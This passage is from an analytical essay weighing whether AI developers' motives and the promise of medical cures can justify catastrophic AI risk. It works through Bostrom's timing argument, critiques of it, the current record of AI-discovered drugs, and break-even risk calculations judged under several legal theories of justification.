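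People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He is more impressed by the 14-day wait, which he expects would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley also argued that the company was doing more than delaying, and counted the transfer of researchers among its sacrifices.

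Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The shares may have risen for unrelated reasons, and one day's price does not show what the delay will cost in lost sales. But a sacrifice that makes the company more valuable is a poor test of whether its leaders would put safety before money. Ortutay also describes a review by the nonprofit METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company may be moving faster than it used to even after the delay.

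A better test came in February, when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the company warned investors that the dispute might drive away other customers. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for a principle, though this principle was unrelated to curing disease.

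### Why careful conduct is weak evidence of motive

Amodei's theory of a Race to the Top makes his own conduct harder to interpret. He holds that responsible practices win over recruits, customers and journalists. If so, a company that wanted only to be rich and admired would adopt many of the same practices. The better the Race to the Top works, the less we can learn about a developer's motives from its responsible behavior. We could distinguish a company with other motives only by conduct that loses it more than it gains over years, and outsiders usually cannot calculate those losses and gains.

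Enoch's warning about the motives of states also applies to AI companies, since trustees, founders, investors and researchers at one company may all want different things. Sutskever's question to Altman avoided this problem because it was put to one person.

Private papers written at the time of a decision would be the best evidence of developers' motives, especially if they showed how directors had treated equally dangerous projects with no public benefit. Brockman's diary is closer to this kind of evidence than any charter or essay. But it records what one founder thought about a company's legal form in November 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and does not show why he or anyone else is building AI now.

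## Whether curing disease can justify AI risk taken for profit or prestige

A developer's motives matter only if the benefits of AI can outweigh its dangers, since the deeds view and the reasons view both require that. Some writers think the benefits could outweigh even a very large danger.

### The case for going ahead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure every disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make, with Russian roulette.

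His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once. Launching it then increases life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If better medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

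These figures compare launching superintelligence now with never launching it. In Bostrom's later models, developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk, though people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. On most of his assumptions, the best delay is at most a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so his rough advice is to reach that point quickly and then perhaps pause before using the system widely. He adds that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

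A deeds theorist could use this argument unchanged. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that some people may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence, but his calculations don't include their motives.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He does not demand that everyone on Earth agree, which would amount to a ban.

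This objection exposes a weakness in the comparison with surgery. The heart patient decides for herself, and she both takes the risk and gets the benefit. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. A healthy child might therefore face much of the danger so that someone else can be cured.

Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom told readers in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that this is the correct approach, but it makes a big difference. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* challenges the usual argument for delay, which is that extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and that this is far worse than a delay in medical progress. Someone could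 give future people much less weight than this argument does and still think that a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone is worse than the certain death of 5 per cent of the population. Bostrom's calculations treat the two as equal.

His models also overstate how many people would die during a short delay. To match an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 per cent of the population, dies each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, which is only 0.8 per cent of 8 billion people. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent and safety research reduces it by a fifth each year. Waiting one year then lowers the risk by about one percentage point, which justifies the delay if 0.8 per cent of people die during that year, but not if 2.5 per cent do. With the lower death rate, the best choice under Bostrom's own formula is to wait a little over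 two years instead of launching immediately. His higher rate makes more sense over several decades, because the people now alive will grow old.

### What AI has delivered in medicine

The benefits in Bostrom's models are still forecasts. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an online tally last checked on 25 November 2026, lists none and reports that American and European regulators have not approved any drug discovered by AI. The candidate nearest to a decision is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the US Food and Drug Administration should rule in early 2027. People disagree about whether AI discovered it. The company behind it combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

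Rentosertib fits the label better, because AI identified both the protein the drug acts on and the molecule itself. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial* (2026) reports that, in an earlier and smaller trial, patients on 60 milligrams a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks.

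Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, the large test that normally comes before approval. According to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The company expects initial results by December 2029 and, if they are good, approval by September 2030. Only about 25 to 30 per cent of drugs get past Phase 3, and even if rentosertib succeeds, it would probably be a treatment rather than a cure.

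The wider record is mixed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that few AI-discovered drugs have reached human trials. These drugs tend to do better than others in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but may not keep this advantage in later trials. A drug that Verge Genomics developed with AI for the nerve disease ALS failed at an early stage. Dogum (2026), in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, is optimistic that AI will improve drugs but strongly doubts that it will cure most diseases within ten years.

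None of this tells us much about what the AI of 2026 can do for medicine, because drugs take so long to test. Zasocitinib, for instance, grew out of modelling done around 2016. But all of this does mean that a developer can now offer only a chance of cures in its defence.

AI already helps doctors in other ways. American regulators have authorised 1,614 medical devices that use it, mostly for reading scans. Hospitals can get this benefit without anyone building a system that might escape human control, so the benefit doesn't help justify building one.

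### Benefits that need the risk

As in the field trial, a benefit can justify a danger only if there is no safer way to get it. AI developers therefore have to show what their path would achieve that a safer one would not.

One safer path is to build specialised systems. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, which helps biologists understand diseases and look for drugs. It cannot write software, plan a cyberattack or persuade people. Specialised systems can still be dangerous, since one that designs medicines might also design poisons, but they do not raise the same fear as a general system that might pursue its own aims. AlphaFold's achievements therefore cannot justify the extra danger of a frontier model. Neither can rentosertib, which came from Insilico's own drug-discovery software.

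Developers can answer that specialised systems will not be enough. Knowing a protein's shape is one step among many towards a treatment, and a general system might do the work of thousands of scientists at every step. DeepMind also built AlphaFold while pursuing much broader ambitions in AI, and used techniques that other researchers had developed for processing language. This is a good reason not to assume that specialised systems would do well if all general research stopped. But those techniques existed years before today's frontier models, so AlphaFold's history does not show that medicine needs the most dangerous work.

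Another safer path is to build the same general systems more slowly. Most people would still get the cures eventually, so hurrying benefits only those who would die or suffer in the meantime. Progress with specialised systems could make that group smaller. Bostrom accepts that medical breakthroughs without superintelligence could push back the best launch date considerably. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years.

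Going slowly is also dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that continues its safety research during a pause while its existing systems still pose some danger. A pause is worthwhile only if the research reduces the danger of later development by more than the danger those systems pose during the pause. The laboratory may also have more computing power after the pause, so it may not resume at the same pace. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could push the work towards armies or less careful developers. We should therefore compare the faster path with a slower path that people could actually follow.

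### A break-even sum

Suppose that the faster path would bring a set of cures five years sooner, that these cures would save 10 million lives a year, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The *added risk* is the chance of catastrophe on the faster path minus the chance on the slower one. The two paths are equally good when the added risk is:

- lives lost through delay: 5 × 10 million = 50 million
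- break-even added risk: 50 million / 8 billion = 0.00625, or about 0.6 per cent

The break-even risk depends heavily on the assumptions. Ten million is about a sixth of the people who now die each year. If the faster path prevented every death, the break-even risk would rise to about 3.9 per cent. If the cures that would prevent 10 million deaths a year had only an even chance of arriving, it would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

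The sum also treats all deaths alike, although most people who die of disease are old and a catastrophe would kill children too. If each cured patient gained 15 years and each victim of a catastrophe lost 40, the break-even risk would be:

- (50 million × 15) / (8 billion × 40) = 0.0023, or about 0.2 per cent

Cures for ageing would remove most of this difference, because old and young people alike could then expect very long lives.

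Including future generations in the calculation would lower the acceptable risk, as would including catastrophes that leave people alive but powerless. Including the chance that AI might relieve pain and poverty or help prevent wars would raise it. The calculation also leaves out consent, and it gives deaths caused by something a developer built the same weight as deaths from disease among patients waiting for a cure. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save will want the benefits to far exceed the dangers.

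A single company can count only the lives saved by its own contribution. If its rivals would have produced the same cures a month later, it saves a month's worth of lives, about 830,000, and the break-even figure drops to about 0.01 per cent. The company may fairly reply that its rivals would have created most of the danger too, but it has to count cures and danger in the same way. It cannot take credit for all of the cures while accepting responsibility only for the small amount of danger it added.

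Nobody knows the added risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that in surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome on that scale. These are estimates of the total risk. The added risk could be anywhere from a small part of that total, if slowing down would achieve little, to nearly all of it, if slowing down would solve the problem.

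### The verdicts at 0.3 and 5 per cent

We can compare the theories at an added risk of 0.3 per cent, which is below the break-even figure, and at 5 per cent, which is well above it. The expected gain is 50 million lives in both cases. The expected loss is 24 million lives at 0.3 per cent and 400 million at 5 per cent.

Suppose three developers, each a single person, choose the faster path. The first wants to cure disease. The second knows about the cures but wants only profit. The third also wants profit, and mentions cures only when critics complain about the danger. He would belong with the first if he had secretly wanted the cures all along, and with the second if he had known about them and not cared. The table is therefore based on the assumption that he hadn't thought about cures until critics complained.

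The table also assumes that all three accept the estimate of the danger and that the evidence supports it. It further assumes that curing disease and making money are permitted reasons, that profit alone is far too weak to outweigh the danger, and that chances can count as reasons. It does not consider consent.

| Position | Wants cures (0.3%) | Knows of cures, wants profit (0.3%) | Thinks of cures only when criticised (0.3%) | All three (5%) |
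|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeds view, by all the facts | Depends on what happens | Depends on what happens | Depends on what happens | Depends on what happens |
| Deeds view, by the available evidence | Justified | Justified | Justified | Not justified |
| Deeds view, by the developer's beliefs | Justified | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Gardner in 1996, if all reasons count | Justified | Justified | Justified | Not justified |
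| Gardner in 1996, if only intended results count | Justified | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Simester's rule for intended harm | Justified | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Simester's rule for risked harm | Justified | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Edwards's three conditions | Justified, if on reasonable grounds | Not justified, unless the cures were a condition | Not justified | Not justified |
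| Alexander and Ferzan's jury instruction | Not reckless | Not reckless | Reckless | Reckless |

As in the field trial, a deeds view based on all the facts gives developers no guidance when they have to decide, because its verdict depends on how things turn out.

A good motive cannot justify a 5 per cent risk. A developer who longs to cure cancer still expects to cause eight deaths for every life he saves. On the reasons view, a risk can be wrong even when the deeds view accepts it, but good reasons cannot justify a risk that is expected to kill more people than it saves.

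Tests based on a developer's own beliefs can clear him even when those beliefs are unreasonable. Someone who sincerely thought that the added risk was 0.3 per cent, when the evidence pointed to 5 per cent, could pass the belief-based deeds view, and a jury following Alexander and Ferzan's instruction would not find him reckless. Motives can distort such beliefs. Haggstrom suspects that Amodei is driven more by glory and ambition than by money, and worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage him to reason his way towards what he already wants. This is only Haggstrom's impression of one man, but the danger is real for anybody who stands to become rich or famous. Edwards guards against it by requiring reasonable grounds.

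At 0.3 per cent, the theories disagree about the profit-seeker who knows about the cures. His conduct is unacceptable under Gardner's narrower reading and Simester's rule for intended harm because of his motive. It is acceptable under Simester's more lenient rule, Alexander and Ferzan's instruction and the belief-based deeds view because he knew of a large enough benefit. Of Simester's two rules, the lenient one fits ordinary AI development, since developers do not need a catastrophe to make money. The stricter one would apply if a developer deliberately let a system hurt people to learn from the results.

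Edwards's verdict depends on whether the profit-seeker, like the conditional owner of the field trial, would have called off the project if there were no prospect of cures. His later test, which treats a justification as an excuse with something added, would probably give a similar result.

The developer who thought of cures only after people criticised him fails every test based on what he knew or wanted, except the generous reading of Gardner. The risk he took is also justified on the evidence-based deeds view, though many of that view's supporters would still blame him for taking it.

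### Profit and prestige that depend on cures

A developer who wants profit may also intend to cure disease. Suppose one developer plans to make money by selling cancer drugs and another by selling advertising. The drug seller needs the cures to make money, so she intends them, if only as a means. On the reading of Gardner that counts only intended results, she can probably cite the cures to justify the risk, but the advertiser cannot. Similarly, someone who wants to be remembered for ending Alzheimer's disease intends to end it, while someone who wants prestige for building superintelligence first need not intend any cure.

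These motives can also affect which risks people take. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An executive might have a 6 per cent chance of dying within five years from a disease that the faster path would cure. If she cares only about staying alive, she should accept an added risk of up to about 6 per cent, ten times the break-even figure for the public. The 5 per cent path would appeal to her, though it would be a terrible choice for everyone else.

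She does act for the sake of a cure, and Gardner allows that saving oneself can be a good enough reason when the numbers support the act, but here they do not. A deeds theorist can condemn her choice without mentioning her selfishness, but a regulator who knew she was selfish would have good reason to check her estimates.

### When a company has several motives

Real developers are companies, and the people in a company often want different things, so it may make no sense to ask which column of the table a company belongs in.

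We can still ask what would have changed a particular decision, without having to find a motive that belongs to the company as a whole. Suppose the faster path needs votes from three of a company's five directors. Two vote for it because of the cures, and three because of the profit. Without the prospect of cures it would still have had three votes, but without the profit it would have had only two. The decision therefore depended on the profit and not on the cures, even though two directors sincerely wanted to help patients. If three had voted for it because of the cures and two because of the profit, the decision would have depended on the cures.

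This test shows only whether the cures were a condition of the decision. Two of the directors were aiming at the cures, so on the reasons view they might have been justified in voting as they did while their colleagues were not. That matters if a prosecutor charges the directors individually, but it does not settle whether the company was justified.

It is also hard to know how directors would have voted on a frontier model with no medical uses. They never see such a proposal, since a general model can help with almost anything. Choices between cures and money are better evidence of a company's motives. A company might have to decide whether to give scarce computing power to a disease that affects only poor countries or to a product with paying customers. It might have to decide whether to share a discovery about a disease with a rival that could develop a drug sooner, or whether to accept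 a slower schedule that would offer nearly all of the same cures with less danger and lower profits. A company that repeatedly chose the money in such cases could hardly claim that the cures had guided its decisions.

The same method can test how a company treats the danger. Before starting, its directors could write down the added risk at which they would stop, and they could let outsiders see the estimates as they change. If the estimate rose from 0.3 to 5 per cent and the work continued, the company would no longer be justified on any view that takes probabilities into account, whatever diseases its directors had hoped to cure.
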